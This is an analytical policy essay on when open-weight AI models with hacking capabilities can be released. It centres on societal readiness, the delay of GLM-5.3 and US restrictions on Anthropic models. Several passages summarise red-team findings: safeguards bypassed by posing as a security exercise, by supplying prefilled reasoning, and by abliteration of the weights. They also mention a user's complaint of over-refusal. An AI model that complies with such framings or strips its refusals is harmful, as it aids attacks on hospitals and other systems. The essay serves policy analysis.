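The same model can therefore be too dangerous to release at one time and acceptable at another. Suppose a model can break into an old type of hospital server. In March, thousands of these servers are reachable from the internet, so the risk is too high. By September, hospitals have isolated most of them, and the developer publishes the weights. In December, someone releases a program that helps the model carry out longer attacks. The risk is too high again, but the developer can't withdraw the weights.

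Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may publish green-zone models with ordinary documentation and monitoring. They should restrict access to yellow-zone models or widen it in stages, and suspend the release of red-zone models until a new evaluation.

Parts of the framework are strict. Tse and colleagues want a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They also want developers to train a model for harmful tasks before releasing it, to find out what attackers could do with it.

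The framework is weakest on resilience, for which it provides no unit, indicators or minimum. It recommends a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions together instead of a test for each, with good reason, because a dangerous capability matters less if the systems it threatens are well isolated. But two assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, and nobody could show that either was wrong. Tse and colleagues accept that "different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model".

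They also leave the decision to the developer. Z.ai benefits from publishing its models, and a standard without numbers would rarely force it to delay a release. The framework does call for an outside audit when an open-weight model exceeds the best hosted ones, but that rule would seldom apply because open-weight models have trailed by months on most measures. A model that only matches the best hosted models needs standardized tests, even if the public has never had access to those models.

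It is also unclear whose resilience counts. Tse and colleagues refer to the "receiving society", but published weights become available in every society at once. A developer that has to consider the least prepared country may never be able to publish a capable model, while one that considers only its own country imposes the risk on people elsewhere whose defenses nobody has checked.

The framework's retesting schedule has a similar gap. It calls for developers to test again after a material change to the training data, the model's design, its tools or the way they release it, but not after a change in society's defenses, such as a screening program losing its funding.

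### Tiers of openness

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, recommends making models open in proportion to their demonstrated safety, so release would depend more on the model than on society's defenses. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeds a defined risk threshold but would clearly benefit science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't expose the weights. A model that is unsafe at every level of access would stay unpublished.

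Özcan and colleagues also want governments to prepare for misuse by setting up teams to respond to AI incidents, national systems for reporting them and regular exercises with simulated attacks. They propose doing this alongside tiered release but don't specify how much of it a country must finish before a model can move to a more open tier, so a developer could follow their proposal without knowing whether any hospital was ready.

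Safety cases, a method that AISI has promoted, could provide a useful format for the evidence. In a safety case, a developer makes a precise claim about a system, presents evidence and explains why it supports the claim. AISI's approach concerns AI systems, but a certifier could use the same structure for hospitals or water companies.

### A sample readiness statement

A readiness statement would make one claim about one threat, such as criminals using a model to attack hospitals. The claim could be:

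*A criminal group with the model, no safeguards, $10,000 of computing and no inside help could not stop emergency care for more than 24 hours at more than 5% of the country's hospitals.*

The claim specifies the attacker's resources because an attacker with unlimited money would defeat almost any hospital's defenses. It also specifies the harm as patients losing access to emergency care, because hospitals will continue to have break-ins.

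The table lists evidence that could support the claim. The required values are illustrative, and a real certifier would have to consult hospitals and security specialists before setting them.

| Indicator | Required value | Who supplies the data | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found by the model in common hospital software that have a released fix | 95% | An auditor with access to the developer's confidential findings | 30 days |
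| Hospitals with those fixes on every system reachable from the internet | 80% | The national cyber agency, from scans and hospital records | 14 days |
| Hospitals with an unpatchable device reachable from the internet | Under 2% | The national cyber agency | 30 days |
| Hospitals that notice a simulated break-in within four hours | 80% | Outside testers | 6 months |
| Hospitals that restore emergency-care systems from backups within 24 hours | 90% | The health agency, from rehearsals | 12 months |
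| Hospitals where a red team using the model could stop emergency care for over 24 hours | 0 of 60 tested | A government AI institute | 90 days |

The age limits differ because some facts change faster than others. New flaws can make last month's installation figures useless, while a hospital that restored its systems in spring can probably still do so in autumn. Each piece of data would have to be within its age limit on the day the developer publishes the weights.

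The red team provides the most direct evidence. It would attack 60 randomly chosen hospitals, stopping before it did damage, then use a copy of each hospital's systems to see how long an outage would last. If it fails at all 60, the share of vulnerable hospitals is below 5%, at 95% confidence. If it succeeds at one, that upper limit rises to about 8%, and the test no longer supports the claim.

A statement also needs to specify what would prove it wrong or make it out of date:

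- Criminals using a weaker model stop emergency care for more than a day at over 5% of hospitals.
- Someone finds a serious flaw in software that most hospitals use, and no fix exists.
- A new tool lets the model complete attacks that it failed during the test.
- An indicator falls below its required value, or its data passes the age limit.

The first event would disprove the claim. The others would suspend the statement until someone repeated the relevant tests. After publication, suspending it could still warn hospitals and governments, but it wouldn't reduce access to the model.

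A general-purpose model would need a separate statement for each serious threat, and each one adds to the chance that at least one is wrong. If each of ten statements has a 95% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To be 95% confident in all ten, a certifier would need about 99.5% confidence in each. At that confidence, the red team would have to fail at more than 100 hospitals to support the same 5% limit.

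### How the indicators could mislead

Once a release depends on these numbers, many people have a reason to influence them. The developer wants to pass. Hospital managers may want to look well prepared to avoid blame, or badly prepared if failing brings them money for new equipment. Each indicator can also look good while one group remains unprotected:

| Indicator | How someone could game it | Who could be left unprotected |
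|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a fix | The developer searches briefly or rates serious flaws as minor | Hospitals with rare or discontinued software |
| Fixes installed | Administrators hide version numbers from scans | Small rural hospitals |
| Exposed devices | Hospitals leave devices off their lists | Hospitals that don't know what they own |
| Break-ins noticed | Managers warn staff about the test | Patients at night and on weekends |
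| Systems restored | Hospitals rehearse with their simplest system | Patients of hospitals that refused to rehearse |
| Red-team attacks | The certifier chooses willing hospitals or gives the testers too little time | Hospitals that depend on one weak supplier |

Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals and passes if 80% of them have installed the fixes. Of the 800 that belong to large groups, 90% have installed them, but only 40% of the 200 small rural hospitals have. The national figure is exactly 80%, so the country passes even though 120 rural hospitals are exposed. Requiring at least 70% in every region and size group would reveal the problem.

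The claim itself has the same weakness. Five percent of 1,000 hospitals is 50. Ambulances can take patients elsewhere if those 50 are spread across the country, but there may be nowhere to go if all 50 are in one region. A better claim would also limit how many neighboring hospitals an attacker could close at once.

Random sampling can miss this kind of concentrated risk. If 3% of hospitals rely on the same badly secured maintenance company, a random sample of 60 has about a 16% chance of including none of them. The red team should therefore test major suppliers separately.

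Most of the other tricks have simple remedies. The certifier can choose the hospitals and dates, keep the dates secret, and count any hospital that refuses to take part as a failure. Someone other than the developer can rate the flaws. Better data is harder to get for the third indicator because a hospital can't list a device it has forgotten.

Strict rules can also give the wrong answer. A hospital that has isolated all its old servers may be safe without the latest fixes, and Tse and colleagues want holistic judgment in cases like this. The certifier could be allowed to excuse a missed indicator if it explains publicly which other defense makes up for it. It should not be able to excuse a failed red-team test, because that test measures the claim itself.

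### The US restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two companies' models and then let them return. This gives some idea of the evidence a government might accept, although all the models were hosted.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

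The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. The department's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company later said that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

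The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26 the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based that decision on an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion here means that a model ends up with users the government wants to exclude.

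Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detail about what had changed. The company had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests) that stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls.

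The public evidence therefore concerned the model's safeguards, who could get access and how the company would behave. Neither the government nor Anthropic published a passing score. The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the company had addressed the original concerns. Nothing in the public record suggests that officials checked whether hospitals, banks or power companies had become better protected during those 18 days.

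OpenAI's case was even less formal. At the government's request, the company limited access to its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. After further CAISI testing, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release the models to the public on July 9. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). By that account, OpenAI did not need to pass the tests, although it had waited for the results.

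The government has since developed a review process under a June 2 executive order, which asks companies to offer their most capable models for up to 30 days of testing before release. It finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. According to Fortune (2026), the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. Officials have good reason to hide attack details, but if the thresholds are also secret, a hospital or a small AI company can't know what it needs to improve.

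None of the evidence that led to Fable 5's return would support releasing an open-weight model. Users could delete the classifier, Anthropic could not keep its promise to report malicious activity, and foreign military intelligence would already have access to the weights. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn that the threshold for approving an open-weight model may be "prohibitively high" for this reason. They want CAISI to develop tests that assume safeguards will fail. An open-weight model with dangerous capabilities would always fail such a test unless the certifier also considered society's defenses.

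Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also excluded allied cyber defenders and safety institutes outside the United States. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days. A certifier that blocks a model because society is unprepared should exempt the people who are building society's defenses.

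### Who could certify readiness

A certifier needs to understand both the model and the defenses, see confidential data, withstand pressure from those who want a particular answer, and have its decision obeyed. No existing body meets all these requirements, as this rough comparison shows:

| Certifier | Expertise | Access to data | Independence | Legal power | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strong on its model | Full for the model, poor for defenses | Low | Can withhold its own weights | Its own models only |
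| CAISI or AISI | Strong on testing models | Models that developers share | Moderate, exposed to politics | Mostly advisory | National, with some cooperation |
| Cyber and health agencies | Strong on defenses | Good for public bodies, uneven for companies | Moderate, may judge their own work | Some power over operators | National |
| Licensed auditors | Varies by firm | Whatever a law or contract grants | Depends on who pays | Only if a law requires their approval | Potentially many countries |
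| Insurers | Strong on past losses | Claims and security records of clients | Moderate, with money at stake | None, but they set prices | Many countries, insured clients only |
| International panel | Broad | Whatever governments share | Moderate, exposed to bargaining | None without a treaty | Widest |

A developer knows its own model best, but if each developer certifies its own models, some may apply a lower standard than others. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its hosted model Opus 4 as a possible aid to people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous. Still, each company made its own decision, and no outside body could compare the two models on the same terms.

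Government AI institutes are better placed to test models. Özcan and colleagues want these institutes to lead the work on risk thresholds, partly because formal international standards take too long. CAISI already tests for risks related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Leicht and Phillips-Robins call it the US government's deepest source of AI expertise, but they think neither the government nor private evaluators can yet test models at scale before release. Checking thousands of hospitals as well would require a much larger staff and different skills.

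Cyber and health agencies have more of those skills. A cyber agency can scan hospitals' networks, and a health agency can organize rehearsals. Both may be reluctant to report bad results, because a low score could reflect badly on their own work. An agency may also refuse to approve any release, since it would be blamed for an attack but not for a delay. Deadlines and appeals could reduce that temptation.

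Private auditors could add staff quickly, but a firm that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign the auditor and collect the fee from the developer. The auditor would also need a legal right to data from hospitals and software makers, which a contract with the AI developer can't grant.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, doesn't provide that right. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators, and must report serious incidents to the state. These duties apply only to developers and their models, so a developer could comply fully without anyone checking whether a hospital had installed a patch.

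Insurers have a financial reason to be accurate, because they pay for some of the damage. They also learn about clients' security when they sell policies and handle claims. But past claims are a poor guide to attacks with a new model, and an insurer that fears a catastrophe can exclude it from the policy. Organizations without insurance, which may include the least protected, don't appear in their data. Insurers could supply useful evidence, but they shouldn't certify readiness.

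An international panel would come closest to representing everyone affected by published weights. Özcan and colleagues point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose Scientific Advisory Board regularly assesses new developments in chemistry. A similar board could compare countries' defenses and publish a common method for measuring them. The board would depend on governments for the data, and many would be unwilling to reveal which of their power companies are easiest to attack.

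Experts on such a panel may agree on the facts and still recommend different policies. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organization RAND. Both concluded that AI systems at the time could not create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. But they focused on different kinds of AI, and RAND presented the danger as much more urgent. A panel should therefore publish its members' disagreements along with its verdict.

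The most workable arrangement is probably for cyber and health agencies to measure the defenses and for a government AI institute to test the model with its safeguards off. A separate body, funded by neither the developer nor those agencies, would compare the results with thresholds published in advance and sign the certification. It would publish the overall results but keep the names of vulnerable hospitals confidential.

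The largest gap would remain certifiers' lack of legal power across borders. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, all in China, where an American or British certifier can't stop a release. Even if Chinese authorities set up a certifier, it would have little information about hospitals in Europe or Africa. Certifiers in several countries could each sign a statement about their own country's defenses, using the same model and tests. A developer in any of those countries would then at least know where its model would cause the most harm.

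## The two-week delay of GLM-5.3 as a worked case

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model but withheld its weights for two weeks, until August 28, because of the model's hacking skills. Baptista and Chen's Reuters report on the launch quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case where a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons. Wagner has ties to Z.ai, since Concordia AI wrote its release framework with Z.ai staff. In practice, Z.ai delayed the weights for a fixed period and gave defenders some early access.

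### What Z.ai claimed

According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on particular tasks. Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during this stage. The company had deliberately let the model practice finding flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. But it had not planned for the model to become so much better at exploiting them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

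These are Z.ai's own figures:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger known flaws in C and C++ programs | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Solve as many of 869 exploit tasks as possible | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | The same | 39 | 130 | 247 |

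Baptista and Chen identify the Anthropic model in the last column as Mythos 5, while Z.ai's card labels it Fable 5.

CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, so a high score doesn't show that it can discover new ones. Results also depend on how much the testers tell the model about each flaw. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that one older model's success rate on CyberGym rose from 3.45% to 17.12% when it got more information. Z.ai's card doesn't specify how much GLM-5.3 got. ExploitBench gives credit for each of 16 steps toward an attack, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% doesn't mean it built working exploits for more than half the flaws.

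If the figures are right, withholding GLM-5.3 made little difference to anyone who wanted to trigger known flaws, because DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym and Kimi K3 scored 80.0%. The delay mattered more for building exploits, since Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench.

### The disclosure ledger

Z.ai also opened a public ledger of flaws that its GLM models had helped security teams in China find. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that, after expert review and the removal of duplicates, the ledger contained 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them medium to high severity. But noze, which read the ledger on August 18, described the same 1,097 as high or critical. Some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

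Only 53 of the 2,436 flaws, about 2%, had been publicly disclosed at launch. Maintainers may have fixed more or fewer than 53 by August 14, because finders sometimes publish unfixed flaws and sometimes keep fixed ones secret for a while.

Z.ai's ledger is also hard to compare with Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic counts a flaw as disclosed once it has told the maintainer, even if the flaw isn't public. The totals that noze and My Big Plunge give for the ledger don't include how many flaws were reported to maintainers or how many were fixed.

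The count was still 53 four days after launch. Z.ai's model card, published with the weights, doesn't include a newer count, and none seems to have appeared in the press since. The day after the weights came out, Cornelißen (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved.

The ledger also doesn't measure what GLM-5.3 can find by itself, because several organizations submitted the findings. Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of them, or 56%. Most of the others came from laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and from the security company nsfocus. noze regards the totals as the output of a disclosure program rather than of a model.

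### Who could use the model early

Ordinary customers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day through Z.ai's paid API or a coding subscription that started at $18 a month. Selected security partners also got access in controlled environments, and Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Defenders therefore had two weeks with functions that the public couldn't use, whereas the first Glasswing members had about nine weeks with a model that the public couldn't use at all.

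Baptista and Chen don't name the partners or say how many there were, so it is hard to tell whether the group included the maintainers of the most exposed software or anyone outside China. Z.ai promised to expand the group over time, but verification lost most of its value once the weights were public.

A second program, Open Source Shield, was meant to reach smaller teams. Z.ai said it would audit selected open-source projects, give their developers access to a model for defensive work and add code auditing to its programming product, ZCode. The company announced the program on the day the delay began, so most of the benefit probably came after the weights were public.

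### A date but no criterion

Before it had finished its safety evaluation, Z.ai announced that it would publish the weights "in two weeks after launch". It doesn't appear to have said publicly which results, about the model or about society's defenses, would have made it wait longer, so the weights were due out even if the evaluation went badly.

The model card describes how Z.ai ran its capability tests, down to time limits and software versions. It doesn't include results from the safety evaluation, such as how often the model refused harmful requests, or name any outside reviewers. Z.ai may have privately trained the model for harmful tasks, as the framework its staff wrote with Concordia AI recommends, but the card doesn't report it.

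### What hardening can do for published weights

Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems protect the hosted service, but someone who runs the weights on a private machine can leave them out. Only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people would modify or use the model after publication.

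Anthropic tested how well the training held up and published the results on September 29. @IT's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026) summarizes them. When the testers pretended to be running a security exercise, GLM-5.3 went along with harmful work in 64% of cases. When they supplied part of the model's reasoning about whether a request was safe, the figure rose to 92%. Claude models with their safeguards on did none of the harmful work under the same conditions.

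The testers also altered the weights to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration, for about $4,400 in computing. On three standard sets of harmful requests, the altered model refused between 2% and 12% of the requests. It did as well as the original on scientific questions and scored only a few percent lower on some of the cyber tests.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular got a similar result without altering the weights. Help Net Security reported that Irregular gave the officially released model 13 simulated attacks to carry out, and the model refused none of them. The hardening may have bothered some honest users more than attackers. In a post on the model's download page titled *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, one user, GrizzlyBear5678, complained of sometimes being unable to get anything done, though this is only one person's experience.

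The license also requires any company that sells access to AI models and has more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months to pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This could improve safeguards at the largest cloud providers, but smaller providers and private users don't need a review, and a criminal would ignore the license.

Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on August 27, under a license without this clause. In Anthropic's tests, Flash combined a known Chrome flaw with another known flaw to make a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A developer that delays its largest model for safety reasons should test the smaller versions by the same standard.

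### What two weeks could achieve

Maintainers would have had to fix about 170 flaws a day to fix all 2,383 undisclosed flaws during the delay, assuming none had been fixed already. That is about 48 times the rate at which maintainers fixed Anthropic's findings that autumn, which was about 50 every two weeks. The two programs cover different projects, so Z.ai's partners may have been faster, but probably not by that much.

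Installing fixes would also have been slow. At the pace in Qualys's data, organizations would have installed a fix released on August 14 in at most about 42% of cases by August 28.

Searching for more flaws during the two weeks would mainly have created more work. CyberGym reports that AI agents looking for new flaws caused 759 crashes, which people eventually traced to nine previously unknown flaws, or about 84 crashes to check for each flaw.

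In two weeks, a well-staffed project whose software updates automatically can fix a few of its worst flaws and get the fixes to most users. Security companies can also study the model's attack methods and adjust their detection tools. Some maintainers may have had more than two weeks, because the flaws in the ledger on August 14 had been found earlier. Z.ai could have made the delay more useful by choosing perhaps 20 of the most dangerous flaws, getting them fixed first and reporting the result before it published the weights.

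### Tests after the release

In its September 17 assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it trailed the leading US systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before the launch was mid-April, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic claimed that Mythos-class abilities had spread, and CAISI's estimate therefore fits that claim better than Barry's lag of six to seven months does.

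The two models also scored close together in Anthropic's own tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in four, Mythos Preview in six, and GLM-5.2 in none. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks in July, it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The testers may have used different setups, but open-weight models seem to have improved quickly at building exploits over the summer.

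GLM-5.3 could also find new flaws when people worked with it. In one session with Anthropic's researchers, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Epoch AI later confirmed in a Firefox experiment that the model could build this sort of attack from public fixes.

GLM-5.3 did less well at long attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

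The model's size also limits who can run it. Cornelißen reports that the full weights take up 1,508 gigabytes and that even the most compressed version, which loses much of the model's quality, needs 217. A computer costing about €10,000 can barely load a moderately compressed version. He argues that the release lowered the barrier for attackers less than the headlines implied, since anyone with that much hardware could already have paid $20 for a hosted model. But that model's provider could have banned them. The *GLM-5.3* download page shows about 410,000 downloads in one month, though many of those may be automated or repeated.

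Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with skills like these would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Nobody seems to have publicly traced a real attack to GLM-5.3 since then. That is weak evidence of safety, because victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used. Attackers also didn't need to wait for this model. In the week of the launch, the security firm Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

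### Black October

About seven weeks after Z.ai published the weights, so many serious security incidents came to light within a few days that some specialists began to call the period "Black October". Sundararajan's *Black October* lists several from October 17 to 21. A researcher reported weak keys behind eMudhra certificates, which could let attackers impersonate legitimate websites. The PHP Foundation announced the PHP2Shell flaws, GitLab fixed a maximum-severity flaw, and attackers compromised LiteLLM, a program that connects software to AI models.

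Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* adds two cases in which attackers used AI. Reuters reported on October 19 that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and two days later Microsoft described a hacker who had automated attacks on hundreds of organizations with a tool called ARTEX. The evidence about AI differs a great deal from one event to the next:

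| Event | Known role of AI | Known role of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell flaws | Calif found them with OpenAI's models, and Google's Wiz with in-house models | None reported |
| Break-ins at over 100 companies | A criminal used AI agents | Model not named |
| ARTEX attacks | A hacker automated attacks with an AI tool | Model not named |
| Microsoft's record update | Claude apparently helped find many of the flaws | None reported |
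| Attack on refrigerators in French supermarkets | Speculation only | Speculation only |
| Tampering with AOMEI Backupper updates | None reported | None reported |
| $6.3 billion theft from Binance | Not established | Not established |

Google's threat researchers found that the number of flaws disclosed each month had doubled during 2026 because AI was helping to find them. But Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) cautions that successful attacks may not have increased at the same rate. Some of the attacks in the news also predated GLM-5.3's availability, including the tampering with AOMEI's update servers between April and July.

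The refrigerator attack shows how easily people can move from saying that AI could have helped the attackers to claiming that it did. Researchers at the security company Claroty used about $6 of AI to build working exploits against the same type of refrigeration system in 28 minutes. AI help is therefore plausible, but nobody has confirmed that the attackers had any.

The writer Noah Smith put much of the blame on open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, which he said had "democratised access to high-quality hacking". *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, who said AI had found no new attack paths and mainly let attackers keep trying at great speed. The two views are compatible, because an unskilled criminal with a free model could do a lot of damage with old methods. Smith describes what open-weight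 models make possible but doesn't link any of the October incidents to one.

A longer delay of GLM-5.3 would not have prevented the PHP emergency, because the researchers used other models to find the flaws. GLM-5.3 could still have helped attackers exploit the flaws once the details had leaked, but it failed to adapt the exploit to a remote server in Hacktron's test, which is the only direct evidence on this point. Lambert also found little clear sign of new harm to society in the autumn's events.

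OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer expected defenders to be able to patch every flaw and that they would have to "completely switch the defense model". Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, predicted a "tsunami of vulnerabilities" and too little time to patch critical infrastructure, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). Both companies sell AI tools to defenders and may benefit from such warnings, but the backlog of unfixed flaws gives the warnings some support.

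Finding out how much open-weight models contributed would require better records of attacks. A company that hosts a model can search its logs for an attacker's requests. But when the attacker runs the model privately, investigators usually have to seize the machine or find traces the attacker's software left on the victim's network.

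## Whether defenses improve only after a model is released

A readiness condition assumes that society can build defenses while a developer keeps the weights private. Many supporters of open release think that defenses improve mainly after people can use a model and see what it does. Their objection combines four claims:

- **Defenders need the model itself.** Nobody can build a good filter for a model's phishing emails, or find the flaws it would find, without using it.
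- **Organizations act only when they can see a threat.** A hospital board won't replace old servers because of a model that one company keeps to itself.
- **Wide access finds more than a chosen group can.** Thousands of researchers will look at software that no official partner thought to check.
- **Small early harms teach what forecasts can't.** A few real attacks show which defenses fail, while a forecast may be wrong about all of them.

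If all four claims are true, a delay postpones the preparation along with the danger, and society is no readier when the weights come out. The critics' argument doesn't depend on all four, because if organizations ignore threats they can't see, that alone would waste most of a delay.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

These claims became part of a public dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best US models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model's debut prompted an industry campaign against restrictions. The companies' letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on July 24, and Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories.

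The letter concedes that developers lose control of model weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". The letter doesn't discuss a temporary delay, but requiring demonstrated harm first would exclude most readiness conditions.

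Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, and much of the letter concerns cost and competition. Some also had early access to a restricted model. Eight of the 11 partners that Anthropic named for Glasswing signed the letter: Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. They evidently still saw a need for open models after using a restricted one.

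Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But he rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. (Alignment risks are those from a model that doesn't behave as its developers intend.)

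Amodei says that testing before release should settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a model. Tests can settle only part of that question, because the answer also depends on how fast hospitals install updates and whether DNA suppliers check their customers.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, disputes the value of keeping control of a model at all. He points out that a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that many developers of leading open-weight models are outside the US government's reach. He is right about models that are already public, but before a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who wants to misuse it has to become a customer, deceive one or steal the weights.

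### Whether defenders need the model itself

Mozilla fixed far more Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview than with an older model, which supports the claim that defenders need the model itself. But Mozilla used a hosted model, so the example shows that defenders need access, which a developer can give them without publishing the model's weights.

The older evidence comes from text generators. OpenAI completed its staged release of GPT-2 in November 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because alternatives were already available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, but might set a useful precedent.

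In the same year, Rowan Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, to study how to detect them. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they reported that the best existing detectors told Grover's articles from human ones 73% of the time, while a detector built from Grover reached 92%. They concluded that the generator was the best defense against its own text and cited this as a reason to release such models.

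OpenAI soon got a different result with GPT-2. It built a detector from RoBERTa, another company's model that isn't designed to write text. The detector recognized about 95% of the large GPT-2 model's output and did better than detectors built from GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on a large collection of GPT-2's output, which a developer can share without sharing the weights.

Neither detector led to a lasting defense. In 2023 OpenAI offered a more general detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The company withdrew it within six months because it was too inaccurate. A detector now has to recognize text from many models, often after a person has edited it, so it can suggest that a text came from AI but can't prove it. By 2023 researchers had been able to download and study strong text generators for years, but this had not made detection reliable.

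Some defensive work needs a model's weights. A bank may want to train a model on records it can't send to another company, and a power company may want to run one on a network without an internet connection. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of capabilities that attackers can use. Hugging Face runs the main site for downloading such models, so it benefits if people accept this argument.

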